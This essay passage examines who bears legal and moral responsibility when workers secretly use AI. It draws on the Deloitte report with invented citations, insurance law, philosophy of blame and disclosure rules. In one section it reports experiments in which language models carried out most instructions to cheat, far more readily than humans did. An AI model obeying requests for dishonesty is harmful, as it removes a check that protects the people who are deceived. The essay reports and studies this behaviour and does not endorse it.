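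Deloitte disclosed the cause only after a journalist asked about it. The *Australian Financial Review* sent the firm the four references on 22 August, seven weeks after the date of the report. Deloitte investigated, confirmed that AI had produced the errors, and told the Australian Department of Employment and Workplace Relations. Emails released by the department show that the newspaper asked about errors in court citations on 27 August. The public learned of the AI use from the corrected report. According to the department's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), that report appeared on 3 October and needed further corrections in February 2026. It did not blame AI for the errors, although Deloitte had done so in its letter a month earlier.

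The firm also changed its account of the failure. In September it wrote that staff had received training and reviewed AI output but missed some errors. In October Deloitte (2025) apologised and accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". Both statements could be true if someone looked at the output without following the firm's procedure, but the second is a much clearer admission of fault.

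According to CFO Dive, Deloitte refunded a little over A$97,000 of a contract originally worth about A$440,000, or roughly 22%. No court ruled on the amount, and neither letter includes a calculation. Deloitte could argue that the department still had a usable review of its computer code, since the known AI errors were in references and a case summary. The department could reply that it had paid for independent assurance, and that invented references made the whole report harder to rely on.

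The contract might have given the government other options. The finance department was considering whether the affair was a "Significant Event" under the contract. Deloitte argued that the errors did not and could not have the kind of material adverse effect the contract described. If the government had sued, its damages might have been capped, because an Australian scheme for professional firms limits Deloitte's liability.

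### Professional indemnity insurance

Many professional firms have professional indemnity insurance, which covers claims that their work was careless. A typical policy covers claims made during the policy year, even if the firm did the work earlier, and pays for lawyers as well as damages. Older policies rarely mention AI, but an analyst's failure to open 40 sources is ordinary carelessness, so they would normally cover it just as they would if a junior researcher had made up the figures.

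Some insurers have started to exclude AI from their coverage. In January 2026 Verisk, a company that drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. Those policies mostly cover injury and property damage, so the exclusions would seldom matter to the analyst's firm. The American insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted an exclusion that is a greater threat to the firm, because it is meant for a range of policies that includes professional liability and applies to any actual or alleged use of AI.

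An exclusion this broad does not depend on what the insured firm knew. The manager could ban chatbots, believe that everyone obeyed, and still lose her firm's cover because the analyst secretly used one. An insurer normally has to prove that an exclusion applies, but because this one includes the word "alleged", the insurer could point to a client's accusation that a chatbot wrote the report. A firm with no record of how the analyst worked would struggle to answer that accusation.

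If the policy has no exclusion, the insurer may look at the firm's application. Suppose the form asked whether staff used generative AI for client work, and the manager, unaware that an analyst did, answered no. The insurer could argue that the firm knew because the analyst knew, since the American rule of imputed knowledge applies to a principal's dealings with third parties (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025). Many policies prevent this argument by counting only what named senior people knew.

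A British insurer would rely instead on the firm's duty to make a reasonable search. Hidden AI use is so common that a firm would struggle to call its search reasonable if it answered no without asking its staff.

A firm that gives its insurer a wrong answer may still recover part of a claim. Under the Insurance Act 2015, an insurer can refuse all claims and keep the premium if the firm misled it deliberately or recklessly. If the mistake was innocent or careless, the remedy depends on what the insurer would have done had it known the truth. An insurer that would have refused the business can cancel the policy but must return the premium. An insurer that charged £10,000 but would have charged £16,000 can reduce the payment in the same proportion, so the firm would receive £187,500 towards a £300,000 claim and have to pay the other £112,500 itself.

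An insurer might instead require a person to review all AI output before it leaves the firm. The manager cannot arrange a special review for AI output she does not know about, but she would still meet the condition if the firm checked every report anyway. If the firm did not, the same Act still helps it if it can prove that the lack of review could not have increased the risk of the loss that occurred. That would be difficult to prove for two invented publications, because a reviewer who looked them up could have discovered that they did not exist.

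English solicitors have unusually good protection because their regulator sets minimum terms for their insurance. The insurer cannot cancel the policy because of a false answer on the application form, and it can use only a short list of exclusions. It can seek repayment from anyone in the firm who acted dishonestly or condoned dishonesty, so a solicitor who lied about using a chatbot might eventually have to pay, but the client would still be protected.

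The analyst can also endanger the firm's insurance cover after finishing the report. Most policies require a firm to notify the insurer promptly when it learns of a problem that could lead to a claim. If the analyst discovers the two invented publications in March and tells nobody, the firm may renew its insurance in April without mentioning them. When the client complains in June, the insurer may argue that the firm already knew about the problem when it renewed, and the old policy will have expired.

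## Who deserves blame

The law can make a firm pay for an analyst's mistake even if its managers did nothing wrong, but people deserve moral blame only for what was in some way their own fault. Unlike shares of damages, moral blame doesn't have to add up to 100%, so it's possible that the analyst and the manager are both seriously to blame for the same two false claims, or that neither is.

### Control and knowledge

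Philosophers usually set two conditions for blame, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018). The person must have had enough control over the action and known enough about it. In the entry's example, John presses a button on a wall and starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on. She falls and breaks an arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, he seems to have an excuse.

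The entry describes four things that John may need to be aware of: what he is doing, what makes it wrong, what might follow, and that he could do something else. The analyst who secretly had a chatbot write the 40-claim report knew most of this. He knew that nobody had opened the sources, that his manager would rely on them, and that he could have opened them himself, but he didn't know that two of the publications did not exist.

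Philosophers disagree about how precisely a person must foresee a harm to be blamed for it. Some think the person must believe that this kind of event could happen, while others think it is enough to expect harm of some kind. An analyst who knows that chatbots invent references can foresee a false claim precisely enough for either view. If he had no idea that a client could lose £300,000 because of it, then on the stricter view he is to blame for the false claim but not for the lost money.

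They also disagree about whether the belief must be in the person's mind at the time. The analyst may have read a warning about invented references months earlier and not thought of it that afternoon. If only conscious thoughts counted, people could escape blame by not thinking about the risks. That is a good reason to also count what they knew but weren't thinking about.

### Blame for not knowing

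Even if the analyst sincerely believed that the chatbot had looked up every source, he may be to blame for his ignorance, and through it for the false claims. Philosophers call this tracing, because it follows the blame back to an earlier choice. Holly Smith calls such a choice a "benighting act". Examples would be John throwing away the treadmill's instructions without reading them, or the analyst skipping his firm's training on chatbots.

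Michael Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen have used tracing to argue that people deserve much less blame than we normally give them. In their view, the analyst was to blame for skipping the training only if he knew at the time that he shouldn't. If he thought the training was useless, we have to look further back, at whatever made him think so. He is to blame only if we eventually find a moment when he knowingly did wrong, and there may not have been one.

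Manuel Vargas has raised a different problem, which is that people often could not have foreseen where an earlier choice would lead. An analyst who avoided a research methods course at university, before chatbots existed, could hardly have expected to submit invented publications as a result. Timpe (2018), in *Tracing and the Epistemic Condition on Moral Responsibility*, replies that this is much less of a problem once we look more closely at what the knowledge condition requires.

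Other philosophers think that blame for ignorance need not depend on a past moment of knowing wrongdoing. Wieland (2020), in *Ethics of ignorance*, describes attributionism, on which people are to blame for ignorance that comes from a lack of moral concern. Rudy, in *A capacitarian account of culpable ignorance*, argues that the tracing view has too narrow an idea of control, and bases his own account on what the person was capable of. Under attributionism, the analyst's blame depends on whether he cared if the claims were true, while under Rudy's account it depends on whether he could have been expected to realise that they might not be.

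### The analyst who trusted the chatbot

An analyst who says he trusted the chatbot may have had good reason to, for example if he had looked up its last 500 references and found them all genuine. But an analyst who had never looked one up could not treat the lack of past problems as evidence of reliability, because he would not have noticed them. The theories mostly agree that this second analyst is to blame, provided he knew that chatbots make things up, because he had control and enough knowledge and took a risk with other people's money.

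Hiding the AI use is a separate wrong from failing to check its claims. An analyst who reasonably trusted the AI could still be to blame for letting his manager believe he had done the research himself. His silence is at most weak evidence that he doubted the claims, since many people hide AI use only because they fear looking lazy.

Luck makes it harder to compare how much blame careless people deserve. A second analyst might also submit 40 unchecked claims, all of which happen to be true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*, Zimmerman denies that the consequences of an action add to a person's blameworthiness. On his view the two analysts are equally to blame, although only one has damage to repair. If a firm disciplines only the unlucky analyst, it teaches its staff that unchecked work is acceptable unless someone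 notices a problem.

### The manager who never asked

The theories disagree more about the manager, because she did not know about the chatbot. Zimmerman and Rosen would blame her only if she had realised that she ought to ask and had decided not to. An attributionist would blame her if she failed to ask because she did not care whether the client received true figures, but probably not if she cared a great deal and had never heard of a chatbot inventing a source. On a view based on her capacities, blame depends on whether she could have worked out that the analyst was using a chatbot, for example because the analyst had found 40 sources in an afternoon.

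The third approach fits this case best. Managers are supposed to notice such things, so it would be odd to excuse one because she had never thought about it. The excuse also gets weaker every year. Between a fifth and a third of British workers use AI without their employer's knowledge, so a manager who has never considered the possibility has ignored something widely known. A manager who deliberately avoids finding out is more to blame, a principle reflected in the law on wilful blindness.

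The person in charge could have met her responsibility by having the sources checked, even without asking about AI. She is to blame for passing on claims that nobody had checked, but not for her subordinate's deception. If she had asked him about AI and he had lied, most of the blame for her ignorance would shift to him.

### The manager who set the deadline

Now suppose the manager gave the analyst one day for the whole report. If finding and reading the relevant part of each source takes 15 minutes, 40 sources take ten hours, not counting the time to write. The analyst could meet the deadline only by using AI and leaving most of the claims unchecked.

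The impossible deadline reduced his control over the work, but he could still have asked for more time, submitted ten claims he had checked, or written on the first page that nobody had verified the sources. The deadline is therefore a better excuse for skipping the checks than for hiding that he skipped them. How much better depends on what would have happened if he had spoken up, because someone who would have lost their job had less real choice than someone who would have had an awkward conversation.

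If the manager knew the analyst could not meet the deadline without AI, she cannot blame the analyst for using it. She got the benefit of the chatbot without having to approve it, and could still claim ignorance if something went wrong.

Experiments suggest that people behave worse when they can set a goal and leave the method to someone or something else. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments. In the first two, with 597 and 801 participants, people saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point they reported, so they could gain by lying. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When a machine reported for them, about 75% were honest if they had to write its exact rules, about 50% if they chose examples for it to learn from, and only about 15% if they just set a dial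 between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

A deadline is rather like that dial. The manager says what she wants and when, and never has to tell anyone to skip the checks. But a human subordinate can refuse. In later experiments, people wrote instructions in ordinary language, and human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of those that asked for complete dishonesty, even though refusing cost them money. Four language models carried out about 60% of such instructions in a task about tax and about 95% in the die-roll task. Newer models have since replaced those four, so the exact rates are out of date. But the results suggest that secretly passing work to an AI system can remove the person who might have objected.

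A manager can also innocently set an impossible deadline. If last month's report took a day because the analyst secretly used a chatbot, the manager may believe that a day is enough. She might then give the same deadline to another analyst who does the research by hand. The first analyst is then partly responsible for the pressure on the second, though he never gave anyone an order.

### Many hands

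The West Midlands Police report on Maccabi Tel Aviv went through an Intelligence Manager, several commanders and a chief constable. In 1980 the political scientist Dennis Thompson called this kind of situation the problem of many hands, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for it. Thompson wanted to judge each official by their own contribution rather than blame whoever is at the top or the organisation as a whole. The more complex a technological system is, the harder it is to work out afterwards who was responsible, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*.

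In *Blame and Praise*, Anselm, Bhatia and colleagues (2022) tested how people divide blame in a chain. They put students in groups of five voters and five recipients. The voters voted one after another on how to divide 50 points, and the majority decided. In one version they could give everyone 5 points, or keep 9 each and leave the recipients 1 each. The recipients saw every vote, and one of them could then pay to punish individual voters.

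Recipients mostly punished people who had voted for the unfair division, and punished them more if the result was still open when they voted. They gave the most punishment to whoever cast the third unfair vote, which decided the result. Being the first to vote for the unfair division made no difference on average, but individuals varied widely. Some hardly punished anyone, some focused on the deciding voter, and others punished everyone who had voted for the unfair division.

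People who judge this way might go easier on the Intelligence Manager, who introduced the false match, than on whoever sent the report to the advisory group. But while only one person can cast the third vote, any reader of the report could have stopped the false match alone by looking it up. Each reader was therefore decisive, and adding more readers doesn't reduce the blame on those who had reason to check. Having more readers does give each of them an excuse for assuming that somebody else had checked, and hidden AI use makes that excuse more believable.

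### Whether hidden use leaves a gap

Some philosophers think that AI can cause harm for which nobody deserves blame. Matthias made this argument in *The responsibility gap* in 2004. A machine's manual describes how the machine will behave, so an operator who follows the manual controls the machine and accepts responsibility for it. If the machine doesn't work as described, the manufacturer is responsible. But a learning machine changes its behaviour in use, so neither the operator nor the manufacturer can predict it. One of Matthias's examples is a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office building and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. Matthias argues that nobody had enough control to be blamed fairly, and he thinks it unrealistic to give up such machines.

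*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* treats whether this gap exists as an open question and names Matthias and Robert Sparrow as the main defenders of the view that it does. Other philosophers, such as Daniel Tigard, deny that it exists. An obvious reply to the defenders is that people can control whether they use a machine and what they do with its output, even if they cannot predict the output. Matthias partly agrees, since he allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings.

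He also considers having a human expert check the machine's results, in an example about software that diagnoses lung cancer. He rejects the idea because the software is meant for places without an expert, and he adds that nobody would need it if one were available. Neither reason applies to the analyst's chatbot, because the analyst was the expert and the chatbot would have saved him time even if he had checked everything. The analyst had all the control he needed over the two invented publications, so there is no gap in responsibility for them.

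A better example of an error that nobody deserves blame for is a chatbot misreading a complicated table in a way that even a careful analyst would have missed. But nobody deserves blame when a careful colleague misreads a table either. We call that an accident, and the firm or its insurer pays for it.

Hidden AI use mostly conceals who is responsible. The manager can see that a figure is false but not who is to blame for it. If the analyst used a private account and kept no transcript, she may never be able to prove what he did, and blame that nobody can prove has little practical effect. Concealment also shifts blame from the manager to the analyst. She would have deserved much more of it if he had told her about the chatbot and she had still sent the report out unread, but because he kept quiet, most of that share falls on him.

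The case closest to a real gap in responsibility is one where nobody in the chain knows AI was used, such as when someone mistakes an AI-written overview for an ordinary search result. Even then, that person could be to blame for passing on a fact without looking for the page it came from.

### When the nearest person takes the blame

Too much blame can also fall on one person. Madeleine Clare Elish argued in 2019 that people who work with automated systems can become "moral crumple zones". They absorb the blame for a system's failure even though they had little control over it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) similarly warns against adding human experts to a chain of AI systems merely to absorb liability.

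In *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) found something similar when they interviewed 16 American workers. Five worked in finance, where software approved or refused loans and staff had to explain its decisions to customers. One banker said of the customers, "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me." The staff often couldn't see why a loan was refused, and had little power to correct a refusal that didn't account for something like a bankruptcy caused by medical bills.

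These employers had installed the software openly. An analyst who secretly uses a chatbot chose the tool himself and could overrule it, so he can't complain that he is blamed only for being the nearest human. His manager is more like the banker, because the client will ask her about a figure she can't explain.

The analyst with the impossible deadline is closer to what Elish had in mind. If the firm depends on its staff using AI, profits from it, and enforces its ban only when a client complains, then blaming the analyst protects the firm's way of working. He may well deserve some blame, but the people who made careful work impossible deserve some too.

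When a machine causes harm, people want to punish someone, but the machine is not a suitable culprit. John Danaher calls this problem a "retribution gap", and it may lead people to settle on a scapegoat. *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) reports Steven Kraaijeveld's reply that the wish to punish does not justify punishing anyone. It is better to control the wish.

### Judgement that nobody will stand behind

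Ye (2026) argues in *When No One Owns the Judgment* that the deeper problem is "unowned judgment", rather than AI use itself. Unowned judgment is a claim, evaluation or decision that AI has shaped and that no accountable person or institution is prepared to answer for. A scientist who has AI polish the wording of a peer review still owns the review, but one who submits objections written by a chatbot and couldn't defend them if the paper's authors replied does not own it.

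Ye cites ICML, a large machine learning conference, which in 2026 banned language models for some reviewers and let others use them to understand papers and improve the wording of their reviews. The organisers used hidden prompts to catch people who broke the ban, and rejected hundreds of submissions in connection with suspect reviews. They learned little from detecting AI about which judgements a reviewer had handed to it or whether the reviewer could defend them.

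Ye makes the same objection to rules that only require people to disclose AI use. The analyst could print "AI-assisted" on the cover without knowing whether claim 17 was true, and a journalist who had verified every line might lose credit for admitting that AI had helped. Ye cites interviews in Chinese newsrooms, where journalists kept quiet about AI because colleagues might take it for laziness or weak editing. Ye suggests that institutions instead pick out the judgements that matter most and require a person to explain and endorse each one, respond to challenges and take charge of corrections.

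This idea suits the 40-claim report well. If the manager had picked three important claims and asked the analyst how he knew they were true, he would have had to open the sources or admit that he hadn't. She wouldn't have needed to mention AI. The idea also explains why Chief Constable Craig Guildford was wrong to vouch for his officers when he couldn't defend what they had told him.

However, Ye's position paper uses two illustrative cases and does not test whether the requirement works. People can own a judgement and still be wrong. The analyst might believe an invented claim, learn the argument for it and defend it sincerely. A principal may also want to know about AI use for reasons that owning the judgement doesn't address, such as having paid extra for human writing or needing to keep a file confidential. Ye accepts that asking about AI use may still matter.

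### How people blame those who delegate

Philosophers' theories concern who deserves blame, but people may follow other rules when they assign it. The best-known experiment on delegation is in Bartling and Fischbacher's *Shifting the Blame* (2012). They put students in groups of four. The first player could divide 20 points equally, with 5 for everyone, or unfairly, with 9 each for the first two players and 1 each for the other two, the receivers. The first player could also leave the choice to the second. One of the receivers could then give up a point to take up to seven points from the other players.

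First players who chose the unfair division lost 4.27 points on average. If they let the second player choose and that player was unfair, they lost only 1.31, while the second player lost 3.96. Players seemed to expect this. Only 17% delegated when nobody could punish them, compared with 56% when receivers could. Delegating also had the highest expected earnings, at 5.93 points, compared with 4.80 for choosing the fair division and 4.73 for choosing the unfair one. When other groups played ten rounds, delegation became more common over time, and receivers did not learn to punish it more.

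In another version, the first player could leave the choice to a computerised die with a 40% chance of producing an unfair result. First players who did this and got an unfair result lost 2.98 points. That was less than the 4.64 points lost by those who made the unfair choice themselves, but more than twice the loss of those who delegated to a person. People seem to find it harder to shift blame onto a die, which cannot be blamed, than onto a person.

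Bartling and Fischbacher propose measuring responsibility by how much each person's action raised the chance of the bad result. This helps with the impossible deadline. Suppose a normal report has a 10% chance of containing an invented source when it reaches the client, and a one-day deadline raises that to 40%. The analyst then submits a report that does contain one, without checking, and it goes straight to the client, which raises the chance to 100%. The manager's deadline accounts for 30 of the 90 percentage points added and the analyst's action for 60, so the manager has a third of the responsibility. If she had set a reasonable deadline, her share would have been close to zero. The measure leaves out what each of them knew, so it can only be part of the answer.

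It also assigns no responsibility for harm that didn't happen, and receivers in the experiment hardly punished anyone after a fair result. This conflicts with Zimmerman's view that the lucky and unlucky analysts are equally to blame. It also suggests that careless analysts in real firms will mostly escape blame until an error surfaces.

Feier and colleagues compared delegating to a person with delegating to a machine. Their 149 participants solved ten puzzles and then decided whether another person's pay should depend on the participant's own answers or on a delegate's. The delegate was another participant for some and an algorithm with the same error rate as the participants for the rest. The person affected could raise or lower the decision-maker's pay by up to 40 units, worth €4.

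After a failure, people who had relied on the machine received an average of 12.96 units, compared with 8.53 for those who had used their own answers. Delegating to a person made little difference (8.26 against 7.29). This suggests that a machine's failure reflects less badly on the person who used it. But the evidence is weak. The advantage was about 44 cents and only just reached statistical significance. The researchers did not directly test whether it was larger than the advantage of delegating to a person. Participants were also not significantly more likely to delegate to the machine, so they probably had not noticed any advantage.

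None of these experiments has the structure of the 40-claim report, in which a principal relies on a person who secretly relies on AI:

| Experiment | Who delegated | Who assigned blame | Was the delegation hidden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartling and Fischbacher | A person, to another person or a die | Someone the decision affected | No, receivers judged with full knowledge of each move |
| Anselm and colleagues | Nobody, as five people voted in turn | Someone the decision affected | No, recipients saw every vote |
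| Feier and colleagues | A person, to another person or a machine | The person whose pay was at stake | No, judges set a separate amount for each case |
| Köbis and colleagues | A person, to a machine or another person | Nobody, as the experiments measured cheating | There was no principal above the person to hide it from |

Bartling and Fischbacher's three-player game supports the idea that a manager can escape some blame by openly giving a decision to an analyst. The second player could not pass the choice on to anyone else, so the game can't show whether the manager would escape more or less blame if the analyst had secretly given the decision to a chatbot. Feier and colleagues' results don't show that the client would be lenient towards the analyst, because their participants judged a permitted choice, whereas the analyst also deceived someone. People are trusted much less when others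 expose their AI use, so the deception could easily outweigh any leniency about the machine.

In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, participants could secretly let a language model decide for them. They did so about 41% of the time on average, and expected others to do it too. Payoffs were no lower than when everyone knew they were dealing with a human. This is evidence that people will hide AI use when they can, and that hidden use need not make the result worse. It doesn't show whom people would blame if it did.

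### Taking full liability or asking first

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind have proposed a way to keep responsibility from disappearing in long chains of delegation. They are mainly concerned with AI agents that pass work to other AI agents until the human user can't reasonably audit the last one, but their framework is meant for human agents too. It includes a "liability firebreak", a point fixed in advance by contract where an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the human principal for renewed authority. An agent that accepts in effect insures the user against failures below it. An agent also can't excuse itself by blaming a subcontractor.

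If the analyst accepted full responsibility, he could never blame the chatbot. That seems morally right, since he chose the chatbot and could have checked its work. It makes less sense financially, because few employees could cover a large loss. The arrangement would better suit a consultancy or a freelancer with insurance. Accepting full responsibility also wouldn't stop an outsider from suing the firm. Nor can a contract transfer moral blame, so a manager who set an impossible deadline would still be at fault even if the analyst had agreed to take full responsibility.

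Asking first would give the manager back the choice that hidden AI use takes away. But she can't answer a question about every prompt, and Tomašev and colleagues warn that people who receive too many requests start approving them without thought. They want stricter safeguards for irreversible actions, such as emailing an outsider, than for drafts. In the example, the analyst would do more good by asking once before the report goes to the client than by asking 20 times while writing it.

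The proposal has a more basic problem with human agents. A developer can program an AI agent to stop at a firebreak, but an analyst who wants to hide his use of a chatbot can ignore it. A firm could deal with this by treating anyone who submits work without asking first as having accepted responsibility for all of it, whatever tools they used. It could apply that rule without having to detect AI.

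Blaming the analyst for not asking would be fair only if asking were a real option. Suppose the manager refuses every request to use AI or extend the deadline. The analyst can then only miss the deadline or take the blame for work he had no time to check, which makes him the crumple zone that Tomašev and colleagues want to avoid. The manager therefore needs a matching obligation. If she refuses the chatbot, she has to allow enough time to do the work without it or ask for a shorter report.

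## Rules that require workers to disclose AI use

The manager could order the analyst to disclose his use of AI instead of hoping that he speaks up. Courts, governments, scientific journals and software projects have written many such rules since 2023. Each rule has to specify what triggers the duty, what the worker must disclose, to whom and when, and what happens to workers who do or don't comply.

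Local Rule 7.2(f) of the federal court for the Northern District of Texas requires anyone who files a brief prepared with generative AI to disclose that on the first page, under a set heading. The judge can then ask which parts the AI helped to prepare. Filing a brief without the disclosure counts as certifying that nobody used generative AI for any of it.

Most rules lack that last provision, so a reader who finds no disclosure can't tell whether the writer used no AI, forgot the rule or ignored it. In Texas, omitting the disclosure certifies to the court that no AI was used, which can be false without the signer knowing. The New York lawyer in *Lifetime Well*, whose clerk had secretly used AI research tools, would have given a Texas court a false certificate by leaving the heading off.

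### Disclosing any use

The broadest rules cover every use of AI. *Conducting Eating Disorder Research in the Era of Generative AI*, which contains guidelines from a specialist journal, tells authors to disclose "any use" of generative AI in preparing a manuscript, including editing and summarising. It also recommends that every manuscript state whether the authors used AI, so that readers don't have to guess what a missing statement means. Many computer science conferences follow the policy of the ACM, a society for computing researchers. Under this policy, authors may create content with AI but must fully disclose it, and they should disclose if they are unsure whether they need to.

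If a rule required workers to disclose all AI use, they wouldn't have to decide whether a particular use was important enough to mention. They would still have to notice that they had used AI, which is harder now that search engines and word processors contain it. If everybody complied, nearly every document would carry a disclosure, and managers would not know which ones needed their attention.

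Journals often exempt minor AI help from disclosure. Matsubara (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing*, points out that many require disclosure when AI edits a text but not when it checks grammar, without giving clear criteria for telling the two apart. A chatbot asked to correct a sentence's grammar may rewrite the sentence.

### Disclosing use that matters

The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, has a more precise rule. Programmers send proposed changes, called patches, to maintainers, who decide whether to accept them. Under the *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, programmers should disclose when a tool created "a meaningful amount of content" in a patch. This includes a new function written by a chatbot, or a file that a chatbot wrote and a person cleaned up by hand, but not spelling corrections or automatic reformatting. The guidelines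 suggest listing the tools, the prompts, the affected parts of the patch and the tests.

The project also introduced a tag for AI-assisted patches, which originally named the AI model. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), the developer Sasha Levin promised to write the policy down but did not commit to enforcing it. In July 2026, Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants* circulated a proposal by another developer, Christian Brauner, to shorten the tag to "Assisted-by: LLM" (large language model). Brauner argued that model names gave companies free advertising while adding "little or no useful information". At least one maintainer was already deleting the tags. The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* adopted the shorter form. It also lets only humans sign off a patch and makes them responsible for reviewing all AI-generated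 code in it.

By October the Linux kernel was moving to drop the tag requirement. Posch (2026), in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*, reported that the kernel had dropped it, but a day later Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) described the change as a proposal. LPAR's blog post *Corporate Linux* (2026) quotes a report that the requirement "will be removed" but that maintainers still want to know how a programmer made a patch. Programmers are to explain this in the cover letter, the message that accompanies the code.

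A maintainer who learns about the AI from a cover letter can decide how closely to review the patch. The tag was part of the permanent record of changes, so someone who found a fault years later could see it. The blogger complains that it will now be hard to tell whether AI-generated code introduced a defect. Similarly, a covering email is enough for a manager who only wants to decide how to check a report, but a manager who may need to trace an error later should keep the disclosure with the report.

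Courts can also require disclosure only for significant uses of AI. The Federal Court of Canada's May 2024 notice requires a declaration when AI generated any of the content in a document prepared for a case, but not when AI only suggested changes to something a person had written.

It is hard to decide in advance which uses matter enough to disclose. In *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026) asked 109 computer science researchers to rate how necessary disclosure was for 21 research tasks, on a scale from 1 to 5. Generating artificial data scored 4.02 and proposing hypotheses 3.54, but finding relevant literature scored 2.46 and formatting references even lower. They therefore suggest making disclosure optional for the last two tasks.

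However, using AI for those two tasks can do a lot of damage. Deloitte's invented references came from having an AI complete and format citations, and the analyst's two invented references came from having a chatbot find sources. The suggested policy would not have required Deloitte or the analyst to disclose that use.

The same survey suggests a better trigger for disclosure. Whatever the task, participants rated disclosure about half a point more necessary when the AI did most of the work and the author checked it loosely. Close supervision lowered their ratings by almost as much. A rule based on this would require the analyst to disclose that he used a chatbot to find sources only if he hadn't opened all of them.

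### Answering when asked

A principal can also require workers to disclose AI use only when she asks, which is what many freelancers already do with their clients. The British government's procurement guidance, PPN 017, gives public bodies model questions for companies that bid for contracts. One asks whether the bidder used AI to help write its tender and, if so, whether it has checked the answers for accuracy. The reply is for information only, and the buyer is not meant to score it. Another question asks whether AI will form part of the goods or services.

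When a principal asks directly about AI use, a worker can't easily claim that it was too ordinary to mention, and knowingly denying it is a clear lie. But the principal has to think to ask, and has to ask someone who knows. MPs twice asked the chief constable of West Midlands Police about AI and got a wrong answer each time, although his Intelligence Manager could have given them the right one. A bidder also answers before the work begins, so its answer can't cover an employee who uses a chatbot six months later.

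A contract can cover the use of AI in the work itself. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency publishes model AI clauses that government buyers can add to contracts, including clauses for suppliers that use AI to provide services. The clauses bind only suppliers whose contracts include them. Deloitte's experience suggests that one approval at the start is not enough, because the errors came from a later use of AI than the one the department had approved.

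US federal contracts have no general clause requiring suppliers to disclose their use of AI. A White House memorandum of April 2025, M-25-22, tells agencies to consider requiring disclosure in particular contracts, since suppliers may use AI where the agency doesn't expect it. This leaves the decision to officials who may not foresee that a consultant will use a chatbot to write a report.

### Certifying that someone did the checks

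The remaining kind of rule mainly concerns what people did to the AI's output. In May 2023 Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, began requiring everyone who appeared before him to certify either that no part of their filings would come from generative AI, or that a human would check anything it drafted against printed law reports or traditional legal databases. They filed this certificate at the start of a case, so they were promising to check rather than confirming that they had.

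The Supreme Court of New South Wales's Practice Note SC Gen 23, which took effect in February 2025, requires an author who used generative AI for written submissions to verify in the document that the citations exist, are accurate and are relevant. The author can't rely solely on another AI tool for this, so pasting the submissions into a chatbot and approving them based on its answer isn't enough.

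The US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit proposed requiring a certificate in November 2023 but decided against it the following June, reminding lawyers that they were already responsible for checking their filings. A certificate does duplicate that duty, but it also makes the signer consider a specific question. It works only if the signer knows the answer. The clerk in *Lifetime Well* had told the lawyer that the citations were fine, so the lawyer might have signed a certificate in good faith. If the certificate had to name the person who did the checks, that person would answer for them directly.

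| Rule | What the manager learns about the 40-claim report | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose any use | A chatbot helped | Every report may carry the same note |
| Disclose use that matters | A chatbot found the sources and wrote the claims | The analyst may think this too minor to mention |
| Answer truthfully if asked | Whatever she asks about | She may not ask, or may ask someone who doesn't know |
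| Certify named checks | Whether anyone opened the 40 sources | The analyst may lie or rely on someone else's word |

A certificate is the most useful of these to a manager who mainly wants the report to be correct. If she needs to keep a client's file out of chatbots, or the client is paying for human judgement, she also has to know about the AI use.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act imposes several duties to disclose AI use, but none requires an employee to tell a manager about using a chatbot. These duties mostly protect people outside the chain of command or people affected by a decision. The Act distinguishes providers, who develop AI systems or put them on the market, from deployers, who use a system under their own authority for professional purposes.

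| Provision | Who must disclose | To whom | What |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 26(7) | An employer deploying a high-risk system at work | Affected workers and their representatives | That the system will be used on them |
| Article 26(11) | A deployer whose listed high-risk system makes or assists decisions about people | Those people | That they are subject to the system |
| Article 50(1) | A provider, through the system's design | People who interact with it | That they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious |
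| Article 50(2) | A provider | Anyone with software that can read the mark | That AI generated or altered the content |
| Article 50(4) | A deployer | The public | That a deepfake, or a published text on a matter of public interest, came from AI |

The EU changed these dates when it amended the Act in 2026. The duties in Article 26 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, although providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December that year to start marking their output.

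Hidden AI use can prevent an employer from meeting these duties. If a recruiter secretly uses an AI system to rank job applicants after December 2027, the employer may have to tell the applicants about a system it doesn't know is being used. It is also unclear who the deployer is when an employee uses a private account against the employer's orders, because the employer could argue that the system was never under its authority. A freelancer who chooses the tool is more clearly a deployer.

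The 40-claim report falls outside Article 50(4) because it goes to a client, not the public. If the firm published it to inform people about a matter of public interest, the firm might have to disclose that AI had generated the text. Text that has undergone "human review or editorial control" is exempt if a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. A newspaper can therefore print an AI-generated article about an election without a label if an editor reviews it and the newspaper takes editorial responsibility.

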